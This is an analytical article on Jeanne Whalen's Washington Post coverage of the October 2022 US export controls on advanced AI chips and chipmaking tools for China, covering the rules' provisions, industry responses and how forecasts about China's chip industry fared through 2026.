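# Jeanne Whalen's reporting on the October 2022 US export controls on chips for China

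## The reporter, the chips and the controls before October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips and the tools that make them. Companies use these chips to train artificial intelligence (AI) models and build supercomputers. Jeanne Whalen, then global business reporter at The Washington Post, covered the rule in three reports. The first, by Nakashima and Whalen (2022), described the plan on 3 October, four days before the announcement, citing unnamed people who knew of it. *Biden administration clamps down on China’s access to chip technology*, by Nakashima, Whalen and Cadell, appeared on the day of the announcement. Whalen alone wrote the third, *Western suppliers cut ties with Chinese chipmakers as U.S. curbs bite*, which appeared on 17 October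 and covered the companies' first reactions.

The rule mattered mainly because it restricted a whole class of technology for all of China, whereas the US had until then mostly restricted chip technology for particular Chinese firms. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), in *A Seismic Shift*, called it the most expansive export control action in decades. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden’s Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, expected it to deprive China of most of the computing power it needed to train AI at scale.

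Whalen spent 19 years at The Wall Street Journal, in New York, London and Moscow, according to *Jeanne Whalen*, a speaker's profile from ITIF, a Washington think tank. She speaks Russian, and she covered politics and the oil and gas industry in Moscow and drug companies in London, according to The Washington Post's hiring announcement, reprinted in Roush (2018), *WSJ’s Whalen to join Washington Post biz news desk*. She joined the Post on 9 July 2018, in a new role covering the world economy as the US upended its trade relationships. She wrote as a news reporter, and the opinions in the three reports are those of the people she and her colleagues quoted.

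### What the chips do and who makes them

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its outputs. Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers, and much of it can run in parallel. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first designed for drawing images on screens, does thousands of these calculations at once, far more than an ordinary processor. One GPU is not enough for a large model, so developers link thousands of them, and the chips have to keep exchanging results. A chip's usefulness for training therefore depends on how fast it calculates and how fast it passes data to other chips. Nvidia's A100, the company's main data-centre chip in 2022, passes data to other chips at 600 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

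Weapons designers need the same kind of arithmetic. To predict how a hypersonic missile heats up in flight, for example, engineers divide the missile and the air around it into millions of small cells, and a supercomputer calculates the pressure, temperature and motion in each cell at each small step in time. This lets them compare designs without a test flight, and physicists use a similar method to study nuclear explosions without setting one off. Officials told Nakashima and Whalen that advanced computing systems can help to develop nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and missile defences. *Recent Actions by Commerce Department Reiterates Increased Enforcement of Export Restrictions* (2022), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, mentions plainer military uses, such as searching satellite images for weapons or bases and filtering communications for intelligence. The image recognition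 that finds a missile base also tags the photographs on a phone. Export lawyers call goods with both civilian and military uses "dual-use", and a seller often cannot tell from an order which use the buyer intends.

No single country makes these chips alone. Nvidia and AMD, the leading designers of AI chips, are American but own no chip factories. They send their designs to foundries, which make chips for other companies. The most important foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. China's largest chipmaker is SMIC, founded in Shanghai in 2000. Its technology was well behind TSMC's.

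Designers and foundries in turn depend on a small number of suppliers, most of them American. An unnamed industry executive listed them for Whalen and Nakashima (2020) in *U.S. tightens restrictions on Huawei yet again*, an earlier Post report that The Nation Thailand reprinted. Three companies sold the software engineers use to lay out chips. Synopsys and Cadence were Californian, and Mentor Graphics belonged to Siemens of Germany but had all its operations in the US. Among the toolmakers, the executive named Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA-Tencor, all in California, and Whalen and Nakashima added ASML of the Netherlands. Applied Materials and Lam Research compete with each other in several kinds of machine, and Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with both, so the executive overstated the case in saying that each toolmaker was the only one of its kind and that losing any of them would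 make it impossible to build a chip. American companies nevertheless supplied so much of the equipment that no advanced factory ran without it, and the controls of 2020 and 2022 relied on that.

### Licences and lists

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled item. Kilcrease (2022), in *The New Russia Export Controls*, explains the usual procedure for dual-use goods. Governments first agree on which technical features make a product useful to an army, mostly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of states. The US puts products with those features on its Commerce Control List. Each government then decides for itself which destinations require a licence. If a product needs a licence for its destination, the exporter applies to BIS and has to wait for an answer before shipping.

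An applicant's chances depend largely on which policy BIS uses to judge the application. BIS normally refuses applications under a "presumption of denial", though it approves some. Kilcrease described applying under a "policy of denial" as "an exercise in throwing time and money down the drain".

A product can be very advanced and still not be on the list. In March 2022, Kilcrease gave GPUs for AI as an example. A listing generally required a military application, and the market for these chips was commercial data centres. The US could legally impose controls unilaterally, but it seldom did so because most other countries had no matching controls and their companies could have kept selling.

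BIS can also restrict particular buyers by putting them on its Entity List. The official definition, which Mayer Brown quotes, covers organisations that the government has specific grounds to believe have acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of doing so. Anyone sending them US goods or technology needs a licence, which BIS often refuses. In 2015, for instance, BIS listed China's National University of Defense Technology for supporting supercomputing programmes and related nuclear activities.

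In 2020, when the list held more than 300 Chinese entities, Whalen reported in *US mulls cutting trade with China's biggest semiconductor manufacturer* that the Pentagon was considering whether SMIC should be added. She cited a defence contractor's findings that SMIC had worked with a state-owned maker of military electronics. The Commerce Department listed SMIC that December over what the Associated Press described as alleged ties to the Chinese military. By September 2022 the list had grown to about 600 Chinese entities.

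A weakness of listing companies by name is that they can reorganise. In November 2020 the telecoms company Huawei, by then on the Entity List, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium. BIS did not list Honor under its new owners, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Honor resumed licensing technology from US firms.

### The foreign direct product rule

Huawei exposed a second weakness in the controls. US export controls ordinarily cover American goods, goods located in the US, and foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content, but a chip from a Taiwanese factory may contain no American parts. The foreign direct product rule extends US licence requirements to some of these goods because of how they are made. According to Froehlich's *Foreign Direct Product Rule* (2022), a foreign product falls under the rule if it is the direct product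 of certain controlled US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose equipment is itself the direct product of such technology or software.

Suppose a foundry in Taiwan etches a chip on a machine from Applied Materials. The designer is not American, and the chip contains nothing American and never enters the US. The chip can still come under US jurisdiction under the second test, because American technology produced the machine. If the rule applies to the buyer, the foundry needs a licence from BIS to ship the chip. If it shipped without one, it would risk being put on the Entity List and losing the American machines, spare parts and software it runs on.

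Rules of this kind had existed for decades in a narrow form. The Trump administration widened them for Huawei, and it took three steps to do so:

- In May 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List. This stopped unlicensed exports from the US, but Huawei went on buying chips that factories elsewhere made with US technology.
- In May 2020 it required a licence from foreign factories that used US equipment or software to make chips to Huawei's own designs. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* presented this as a narrow measure. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed.
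- On 17 August 2020 it extended the requirement to any such chip intended for Huawei, whoever had designed it, and listed 38 more Huawei affiliates.

Whalen and Nakashima covered the last step, quoting an industry executive who said, "This kills Huawei." Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, told them that every foreign-made semiconductor in the world now needed a US licence if a Huawei company had any part in the transaction. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' lobby, objected that the administration had suddenly dropped a narrower approach it had earlier supported.

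According to a Post report from January 2022, carried by Stars and Stripes (2022), Huawei's revenue fell about 30% in 2021, and the company dropped to tenth in smartphone sales after leading the world for part of 2020. Analysts attributed much of the decline to the rule. Some of it, however, came from the sale of Honor, a large phone brand whose sales no longer counted as Huawei's, though the controls had pushed Huawei into selling. Contrary to the executive's forecast, Huawei survived, and by 2025 BIS was warning companies not to use Huawei's AI chips.

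After Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS applied the rule to all of Russia on 24 February 2022, the first time it had covered an entire country, and extended it to Belarus in early March. Kilcrease called the result "the Huawei rule on steroids". The rule had two versions. One covered foreign-made electronics, computers, telecoms equipment and other listed goods for any buyer in the two countries. The other covered almost everything except food and medicine, and applied to 49 Russian and two Belarusian organisations with military links. BIS exempted countries that promised similar controls of their own, so that allied governments would do much of the enforcement. Thirty-seven countries joined the US.

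The Commerce Department later reported that Russia's semiconductor imports had dropped by nearly 70% from a year earlier. How much of that drop the rule caused is hard to say, since financial sanctions and the allies' own controls affected the same trade in the same months. Russia was also an easier target than China would be, because it made and bought few chips and had no industry that could soon replace the imports. China was a huge customer and was spending billions on its own chipmakers.

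Robert Atkinson, the president of ITIF, had likened the rule in the January report to "a magic power" that wears out with repeated use. He meant that other countries would see how much control the US had over them and look for suppliers outside its reach. Nobody could test this in 2022, because replacing American tools in a chip factory takes many years.

### The letters of August 2022

BIS first restricted AI chips for China through "is informed" letters. Its regulations allow it to send a company such a letter to require a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk that a military user will get them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) noted that BIS rarely uses these letters.

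On 26 August 2022, US officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export the A100 or its forthcoming successor, the H100, to China, Hong Kong or Russia. The requirement also covered any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both calculating speed and chip-to-chip data transfer, and any system containing a covered chip. The officials cited the risk of military use or diversion. McGregor (2022) reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* that AMD had to stop shipping its best AI chip, the MI250, but could still sell the older MI100.

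Nvidia told investors on 31 August that about $400 million of sales to China in the current quarter was at risk. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) compared this with the $3.8 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business had earned in the previous quarter, of which it was roughly a tenth. Nvidia would lose the full amount only if Chinese customers turned down its weaker chips, such as the A30, and BIS also refused the licences or granted them too late. Nvidia's shares fell 6.5% in after-hours trading. AMD expected no material effect, but its shares fell 3.7%.

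A day later Nvidia disclosed that the government had granted it three exemptions. It could export what it needed to finish developing the H100, work it did partly in China. It could support its American A100 customers until 1 March 2023, and it could fill orders for both chips through its Hong Kong facility until 1 September 2023. The exemptions protected Nvidia's own operations but did not allow it to sell to Chinese customers without a licence. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that they did little to calm investors.

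BIS can issue a letter quickly because it does not have to publish it, but the letter applies only to the company that receives it. A competitor with an equally powerful chip and no letter could have kept selling. Outsiders knew the terms only from what Nvidia and AMD disclosed. An unnamed source told The New York Times that makers of chip tools and design software had received similar letters. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes weeks of confusion and criticism after this partial disclosure. By mid-September, Reuters was reporting that the administration meant to replace the letters with a general rule.

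## What the reports of 3 and 7 October said the rules would do, and why

The 3 October report by Nakashima and Whalen came out before the rule did. Google News lists the Post's headline as *U.S. to use FDPR rule on Chinese buyers of AI and supercomputing chips* (FDPR is the foreign direct product rule). Four days later the reporters had the rule itself and a preview by a senior official. The Spokesman-Review carried a version of the 7 October report by Nakashima, Whalen and Cadell. *U.S. imposes tough rules to limit China’s access to high-tech chips* called the measures the administration's most aggressive so far against China's access to advanced chips.

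The Bureau of Industry and Security published the legal text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 13 October. Both reports described its main provisions correctly. They were less exact about who needed a licence, and in one place the 7 October report made the rule sound narrower than it was.

### Foreign-made chips

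According to the 3 October report, companies anywhere in the world would need a US licence to sell certain advanced computing chips to Chinese buyers if they used American technology to make them. The October 2022 rule did this by applying the foreign direct product rule in three ways:

- A foreign-made chip above the new performance limits, or a computer containing one, needed a licence if the seller knew it was going to China.
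- A wider range of foreign-made chips and computer parts needed a licence if the seller knew they were for a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 million billion calculations a second on 64-bit numbers, or twice that on 32-bit numbers, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) or less.
- Twenty-eight Chinese organisations already on the Entity List lost access to many more foreign-made goods. They included the National University of Defense Technology, seven national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

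The 7 October report said the restriction covered sales to Chinese firms or organisations "engaged in AI and supercomputing activities". The rule was broader and applied to chips above the limits whatever the buyer's business. Read literally, the report's wording would let a Chinese bank buy such chips for some other purpose. CSIS noted that even an American company running a data centre in China could no longer buy such chips.

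The phrase "Chinese buyers" in the 3 October report is more accurate, but the main provision depended on the chip's destination, not the buyer's nationality. A chip going to a Chinese company's data centre in Singapore was not covered unless another control applied to that company. Hong Kong, but not Macau, counted as China, according to *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022), the text of a 13 October briefing by the head of BIS's export administration.

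Nakashima and Whalen also wrote that the plan would "sweep more broadly" than the control on Huawei. It covered more buyers, since it applied to a whole country, but for most of them it restricted far fewer products. Huawei needed a licence for practically every chip, while an ordinary Chinese company could still buy any chip below the limits. Only the 28 listed organisations faced restrictions close to Huawei's. CSIS concluded that they could no longer have chips of any type made abroad.

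### How the chip limits apply to Nvidia's A100

The rule set limits for calculating speed and data transfer, and a chip needed a licence under this provision only if it reached both. The A100 is a useful test of these limits because US officials had already restricted it by letter in August.

For calculating speed, BIS multiplied the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The limit was a score of 4,800. Bit length matters because longer numbers are more precise but take more work, so a chip typically does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Multiplying by the length largely cancels out this difference. A chip reaches the limit with 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or with 600 trillion at 8 bits. (CSIS gives the limit simply as 300 trillion operations, which is right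 only at 16 bits.)

Nvidia's specifications for the A100 give 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 is therefore 4% over the limit. Its 8-bit speed, 624 trillion operations a second, gives the same score. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a table of numbers. BIS excluded these higher speeds, so the lower figure applies.

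The data-transfer limit was 600 gigabytes a second, counting traffic in both directions over all of a chip's connections to other chips. BIS left out connections to volatile memory, which is a chip's working memory. Otherwise many gaming graphics cards would have reached the limit, since they exchange data with their own memory very quickly. The A100's links to other GPUs alone reach 600 gigabytes a second, so it reached both limits, and from 21 October anyone sending one to China needed a licence.

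CSIS said the data-transfer limit was meant to single out chips designed to work together in large numbers in data centres. China could still buy powerful chips meant for a single machine, such as a games console. The limit left a gap, because a chip could calculate as fast as the A100 and still escape the control if its connections were slower. BIS replaced the test a year later. Rhodium Group's *All In* describes the new version, in which a score of 4,800 was enough on its own for a chip to be controlled. A score of 1,600 was also enough if the chip had enough calculating power for its area, a rule that discouraged companies from combining several smaller chips.

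### Chip factories and the 14-nanometre limit

For China's own chipmakers, the 3 October report gave a single figure. If BIS issued the rule as then planned, Chinese companies such as SMIC and the memory-chip maker YMTC would lose American manufacturing and design tools for chips of 14 nanometres or smaller. The published rule had separate limits for three kinds of chip, and a factory in China fell under it if it made any of these:

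- logic chips, which do the calculating, with non-planar transistors or at a process node of 16/14 nanometres or less;
- DRAM chips, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less, where half-pitch is half the distance between repeated features on the chip;
- NAND chips, which store data when the power is off, with 128 or more layers of memory cells.

The figure for logic chips had hardly changed. Process nodes are labels more than measurements, and what one manufacturer sells as 16 nanometres is roughly what another sells as 14. A factory could therefore have escaped a literal 14-nanometre limit because its process was labelled 16 nanometres. The reference to non-planar transistors closed another loophole. In these transistors, the channel that carries the current stands up from the silicon like a fin, which lets the transistor switch off more completely. The industry broadly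 adopted them at this generation. Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran BIS, also used the 14-nanometre shorthand, putting the logic limit at "14 nanometers and below" at an event held by the think tank CNAS (2022) on 27 October.

The early report gave no separate limits for memory chips, and its 14-nanometre figure is a poor guide to the limits in the rule. An 18-nanometre DRAM factory would have been exempt under that figure, but the rule covered it. For NAND, a higher number means a more advanced chip, which explains the odd phrase in the 7 October report about factories making chips "above or below a certain threshold".

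Nakashima and colleagues gave no numbers for these limits, but experts told them that most were two to three generations behind the world's best technology and matched the level China had reached. SMIC and YMTC fit this description. According to CSIS, SMIC had begun mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Analysis US restricts GPU sales to China*, pointed out that YMTC's 128-layer chips were exactly at the NAND limit. The rule therefore affected existing production lines as well as ones that China might build later.

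The factory provision covered any item under US jurisdiction that a seller knew would help to develop or produce chips at such a factory, so as worded it did not cover design software for a company that had no factory. BIS dealt with most of those companies when they needed someone to make their chips. Estevez gave the example of a Chinese company that designs a chip above the performance limits and expects TSMC to make it. TSMC would need a licence to make the chip and sell it back.

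### What "essentially bar" meant

The 7 October report said that the controls would "essentially bar" exports of American tools that China needed for high-end chip production, and of any US tools or components for factories beyond the limits. Both restrictions match provisions in the rule. BIS added to the Commerce Control List certain machines that deposit very thin layers of metal, such as cobalt and tungsten, to connect the transistors on a chip. Kendler said that only the United States produced these tools. Exporting them to anywhere in China required a licence, however old the factory's technology. For an advanced factory, a licence was required for everything under US jurisdiction, including spare parts. Sellers also needed a licence for most chipmaking equipment, materials and software if they did not know how advanced the factory was.

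Legally this was a licence requirement, not a ban, and the outcome depended on who owned the factory. BIS applied a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned factories. It decided case by case for factories whose owners had their headquarters in the United States or an allied country, considering the level of technology, the customers and the owner's plans for complying. "Essentially bar" is therefore fair for SMIC and YMTC but too strong for a company such as Samsung of South Korea, which makes NAND chips in the Chinese city of Xi'an. The report's phrase "Chinese factories" could mean either Chinese-owned factories or all factories in China, and the sentence is accurate only on the first reading.

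Officials had made the same distinction before the rule existed. Nellis, Freifeld and Alper (2022) reported for Reuters in *U.S. aims to hobble China's chip industry with sweeping new export rules* that letters sent earlier in the year had in effect stopped KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials from supplying wholly Chinese-owned factories that made advanced logic chips. The October rule made this a public requirement for all suppliers and extended it to factories that made memory chips.

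This leniency did not extend to computing chips. The Federal Register text limits case-by-case review for American and allied companies' facilities to semiconductor manufacturing items, though Kendler told her audience that it applied under all the new controls. An American company that wanted A100s for a data centre in Shanghai faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese company.

### Americans working for Chinese factories

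Export licences normally concern products, but the US persons restriction applied to people and companies, even when the equipment involved was otherwise outside US jurisdiction. For example, a European manufacturer can, without asking BIS, ship a machine to a factory in China that makes chips beyond the limits, if the machine contains too little American technology for US law to apply. But an American engineer needs a licence to repair the machine, and so does an American manager who arranges the shipment.

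The 7 October report said that the restriction covered American factories and Americans working in "foreign factories overseas" who supported the production of such chips for China. The report was right about who was covered. The restriction applied to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they worked, to companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone physically in the United States. But the report did not make clear that the factory had to be in China. An American at a TSMC plant in Taiwan did not need a licence under this provision, even if the plant had Chinese customers.

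BIS based the restriction on its power to control Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction. That power had generally applied only to people who knew they were contributing to such weapons. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between civilian and military research and industry, made it too hard for people to know whether they were. It therefore gave public notice that work for any factory beyond the limits could amount to such support. One of the factories affected belonged to YMTC, whose memory chips Apple had been evaluating for iPhones sold in China, according to CSIS.

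The restrictions took effect in stages. The restrictions on chipmaking tools and advanced factories began on 7 October, the day of the announcement, and the US persons restriction on 12 October. The limits on computing chips, the supercomputer controls and the tighter rules for the 28 organisations followed on 21 October. Kendler confirmed that computer makers that had not received letters like Nvidia's therefore had two more weeks to ship machines containing A100s. BIS also issued a temporary general licence, valid until 7 April 2023, that let foreign companies keep having covered chips assembled and tested in China if the final customers were elsewhere.

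### Security or containment

The 7 October report opened with the official reason for the controls, which was that the technology was supporting China's military modernisation and even its development of weapons of mass destruction. Senior officials also told the reporters that China used it for mass surveillance. BIS gave more detail in the rule, writing that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and to improve calculations for designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited China's use of AI surveillance tools to monitor and track citizens.

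The rule's best evidence concerned supercomputers. The National University of Defense Technology had used American processors to build two machines, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, which BIS believed had been used for nuclear weapons work. CSIS reported that after the university was listed in 2015, it built new supercomputers with banned Intel chips obtained through shell companies. This is a good argument for controlling sales to all of China, since a control on one buyer had failed. The rule contained much less evidence that the Chinese military depended on commercial AI chips such as the A100.

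Officials also gave a reason less tied to any particular weapon. In a speech on 16 September, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had said that the United States should stop aiming for a "relative" advantage in key technologies and seek "as large of a lead as possible". Nakashima and colleagues quoted him. Kendler repeated the phrase at her briefing and said the new measures were meant to achieve that lead.

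Eric Sayers, a managing director at the national security consulting firm Beacon Global Strategies, had put it more bluntly in the 3 October report, calling the plan "a form of technology containment" that was meant to "degrade their ability to try to catch up". He was speaking before the rule came out, but others who had read it agreed with him. The law firm Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) also used the phrase "technology containment", and CSIS argued that the administration wanted to push China's chipmaking below its current level.

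The administration said publicly that it was focusing only on the chips, activities and entities of "greatest national security concern", and Kendler said that BIS had drawn the measures narrowly to spare ordinary trade. The range of products covered was largely narrow. The limits left out the great majority of chips, including those in phones, cars and games consoles, and BIS expected only about 1,700 extra licence applications a year. But the limits applied broadly to Chinese buyers, so a hospital that wanted A100s to analyse scans faced the same presumption of denial as a weapons laboratory.

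One provision is especially hard to reconcile with a narrow aim. BIS also required licences, again with a presumption of denial, for items that would help China to develop or make its own chipmaking tools. Such tools are several steps away from any weapon, and they were valuable to China mainly because they would let it stop depending on American suppliers. Sayers's description therefore fits the rule better than the official one, at least for advanced chips. Officials would probably have replied that keeping China behind in these chips was itself a security aim, and Sullivan had more or less said so. Ten days after the announcement, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that technology was "at the heart" of an intense competition to shape the world after the post-Cold War era.

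AI was a minor topic in the reporting. It appeared in the headline of 3 October, and that report listed "certain artificial intelligence applications" and supercomputers as uses of the restricted chips. The 7 October report mentioned AI in two consecutive paragraphs about the foreign direct product rule and did not explain what China's military might do with AI. Most of that report was about chips, factories, allies and the strategic contest with China.

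Kendler emphasised AI more six days later, choosing it as the area that "clearly illustrates" the government's concerns. She mentioned facial recognition and disinformation as well as military uses. But when asked how the rule defined AI, she said that it didn't, and that the controls depended only on a chip's technical performance. An A100 for forecasting the weather in China therefore needed the same licence as one for training a language model.

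## How chip companies and China responded, and the report of 17 October

The chip industry's first response was cautious. In a statement that Nakashima and colleagues quoted on 7 October, the Semiconductor Industry Association said it was assessing the rule's impact and would help its members comply. It accepted the national security goal but urged the government to apply the rule "in a targeted way" and to work with international partners to "help level the playing field". The association's members earn nearly all of the US chip industry's revenue. If other governments did not adopt similar controls, foreign competitors could take the sales these companies lost in China.

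The Chinese Embassy in Washington called the move "sci-tech hegemony". Its spokesman, Liu Pengyu, accused the administration of trying "to hobble and suppress the development of emerging markets and developing countries". For China's advanced chips, the charge is close to Sullivan's earlier public remarks about seeking the largest possible lead. But the new limits applied only to China, so they offer little support for the wider claim about developing countries.

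### The report of 17 October

Ten days after the announcement, Whalen reported that Western suppliers had started cutting ties with some Chinese chipmakers. Her main example was ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment. In an internal letter the week before, ASML had told its US employees to stop "servicing, shipping or providing support to any customers in China until further notice". The company was still working out which factories the rule covered.

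ASML could still ship most of its machines to China without a US licence, but the US persons restriction applied to its American offices and many American staff. ASML's freeze covered US citizens, green-card holders and foreign nationals living in the United States. Its Dutch engineers could keep repairing machines in China if the job did not need controlled American parts.

ASML's letter covered every customer in China, which was more than the rule required. Lawyers told Whalen that Western companies often suspend exports broadly when new US restrictions appear, then resume some once they understand the rules.

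Her other example was Applied Materials, which expected to lose about $400 million in fourth-quarter sales. Applied Materials (2022) gave that estimate in a press release of 12 October, plus or minus $150 million. The company's fourth quarter ended on 30 October, so it expected to lose that much in a little over three weeks.

*US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by TTNews, described a more damaging withdrawal, in which Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research were pulling their employees out of the memory-chip maker YMTC or preparing to. Toolmakers often station staff at a customer's factory to fine-tune the manufacturing process, so YMTC was losing expertise as well as deliveries. One person familiar with the matter expected YMTC to keep some production lines running on stockpiled components.

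The new rule may not have been the only cause of the withdrawals. BIS had also just put YMTC on its Unverified List of foreign firms whose use of US goods it has been unable to check. Firms on the list face restrictions on what US goods they can buy. Bloomberg could not establish which measure had prompted the withdrawals. Investors expected serious harm to the whole industry, and SMIC's shares fell 9.3% in three days.

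### What the suppliers lost

By 19 October, two days after Whalen's report, ASML saw a much smaller problem. In results published that day, ASML (2022) expected the direct effect on its 2023 shipments to be "limited". Bloomberg News' *ASML Sees ‘Fairly Limited’ Impact From Latest US Curbs on China* (2022) quoted a video in which ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, explained that it was "a European company with limited US technology in it".

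ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, expected a larger indirect effect on around 5% of the company's €38 billion backlog, or about €1.9 billion. According to ASML's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2022), these orders came from Chinese factories that appeared to be beyond the limits. ASML could still deliver its own machines to these factories, but they would have less use for them if they couldn't get American machines for the other production steps. Wennink would not say whether 5% was a cautious estimate. ASML was still asking US officials how to apply some of the limits, including the half-pitch measure for memory chips.

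ASML followed the pattern the lawyers had described to Whalen. It first stopped its American staff from helping any Chinese customer, but within days its concern had narrowed to 5% of its orders. It had more demand than it could meet and could sell the affected machines elsewhere. A year later, ASML (2023) expected its annual sales to grow by nearly 30%.

The rule cost Applied Materials more, about $280 million in the quarter, according to the company's *Q4 Fiscal 2022 Earnings Call* (2022). That was less than it had feared, though within the range it had given in October. Total sales still reached a record $6.75 billion, slightly above the $6.65 billion it had forecast before the rule came out, because the company had a long queue of orders and had obtained more parts.

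The effect was clearer in its sales to China, which fell to $1.34 billion from $2.06 billion a year earlier, according to the results Applied Materials (2022) published the same day. Sales to Taiwan rose by more than sales to China fell. The rule probably explains less than half of the fall in China, since the company estimated the rule's effect at only $280 million.

Both big American toolmakers expected 2023 to be worse. Applied Materials warned that it could lose up to $2.5 billion, about a tenth of its annual sales, though it hoped licences and other approvals would reduce this to $1.5 billion to $2 billion. Lam Research, which had earned 30% of its latest quarterly revenue in China, expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion, TechNode (2022) reported.

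Chinese customers then began buying more of the machines they could still get because they feared tighter controls. By early 2024, China accounted for 45% of Applied Materials' revenue, up from 20% in the quarter when the rule came out, according to figures in *The U.S.’s chipmaking sector is ringing the alarm about Washington’s chip war* (Lim, 2025). The share fell to 31% a year later, but quarterly sales to China were $2.2 billion, more than in the same period before the rule. The controls changed what American toolmakers could sell in China but did not shrink the business as a whole for two years.

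### Rasser's forecast that China's chipmaking would degrade

Martijn Rasser, a senior fellow at CNAS, made the boldest forecast in Whalen's report. He said that the US persons restriction "won't just freeze China's abilities in place" but would lead to "a degradation over time". This is plausible because chipmaking tools drift out of adjustment and wear out. Without spare parts and specialists, a factory's yield (the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work) falls, and eventually some machines stop working.

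Less than a year later, SMIC was making more advanced chips than the rule was meant to allow. In September 2023 Huawei released a smartphone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains how SMIC made it. The most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's pattern on the wafer, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML could not sell them to China. SMIC had older machines that use deep ultraviolet light, which cannot print such small features in one exposure, so it split the pattern into several simpler ones and printed them one after another. TSMC had made its early 7-nanometre chips the same way. Each extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of an error that ruins the chip.

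SMIC and other Chinese companies had also been buying better tools. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* (2024) found that the average price of lithography machines imported into China more than tripled between early 2022 and early 2024. The average price of ASML's non-EUV machines worldwide rose by about 20%, so most of the increase must have come from Chinese factories buying more advanced models. The trend peaked in the second half of 2023, when the Netherlands and Japan were adding their own controls.

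Gaps in the rule allowed some of these purchases. An American toolmaker could legally supply an advanced Chinese factory from a plant abroad if no Americans took part in making, selling, installing or servicing the machine. An overhead track also carried wafers between an advanced SMIC factory and an older one, so tools bought for the older factory could help make advanced chips. BIS acted against both practices in December 2024.

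Rasser's forecast also depended on foreign engineers staying out of China, but the US persons restriction kept out only the Americans. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a scholarly comparison with Cold War export controls, reports that in 2025 US officials were still negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands to stop Tokyo Electron's and ASML's staff from maintaining machines in China. The conditions for the decline he expected were therefore never fully met.

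The controls seem to have made advanced production harder. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites reports of equipment shortages, severe bottlenecks and limited yields at Chinese chipmakers. In 2026 SMIC was still making 7-nanometre-class chips. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, described an examination of a newer Huawei phone processor, which found that SMIC had packed its transistors more densely but that the chip used power much less efficiently than foreign rivals. SMIC was also short of capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, considered this shortage a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia's chips than the quality of Chinese designs.

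SMIC's overall results show no sign of decline. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue rose 33.9% from a year earlier to $3.19 billion, and its factories ran at 97.3% of capacity, according to 凤凰网财经's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. It could process the equivalent of 1.12 million eight-inch wafers a month. But these totals combine advanced chips with much simpler ones, and they don't show how many of the chips on each wafer work. SMIC does not include yields in its quarterly results, so outsiders must estimate how well its 7-nanometre production runs.

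China has also continued to advance in memory chips. In September 2026 CXMT, the country's leading DRAM maker, announced mass production on its fifth-generation technology, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

Rasser was therefore wrong that China's chipmaking would get worse. It improved, although the controls probably slowed its progress. The October 2022 rule accounts for only part of that slowdown, because SMIC's greatest handicap is its lack of EUV machines, which ASML had been unable to sell to China even before the rule. The controls also gave Chinese toolmakers a reason to expand and customers who needed them. Rhodium Group found that the combined sales of the five largest listed toolmakers had grown at an annual rate of at least 30% in each of the nine quarters before its 2024 analysis, though even the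 best of them remained well behind their foreign competitors.

### Shih's forecast of cheap Chinese chips

Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor who studies manufacturing, told Whalen that if China could not make the most advanced chips, it might produce many more simple ones. Prices would fall, American and other Western factories would struggle to compete, and Western buyers could end up depending on Chinese suppliers. He called export controls "a little bit of a blunt instrument".

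He was right about the expansion. In late 2024, Rhodium Group expected China to add more capacity for older kinds of chips over the next few years than the rest of the world combined. Lim reported in February 2025 that China dominated the market for these chips, which go into products such as electric cars and home appliances.

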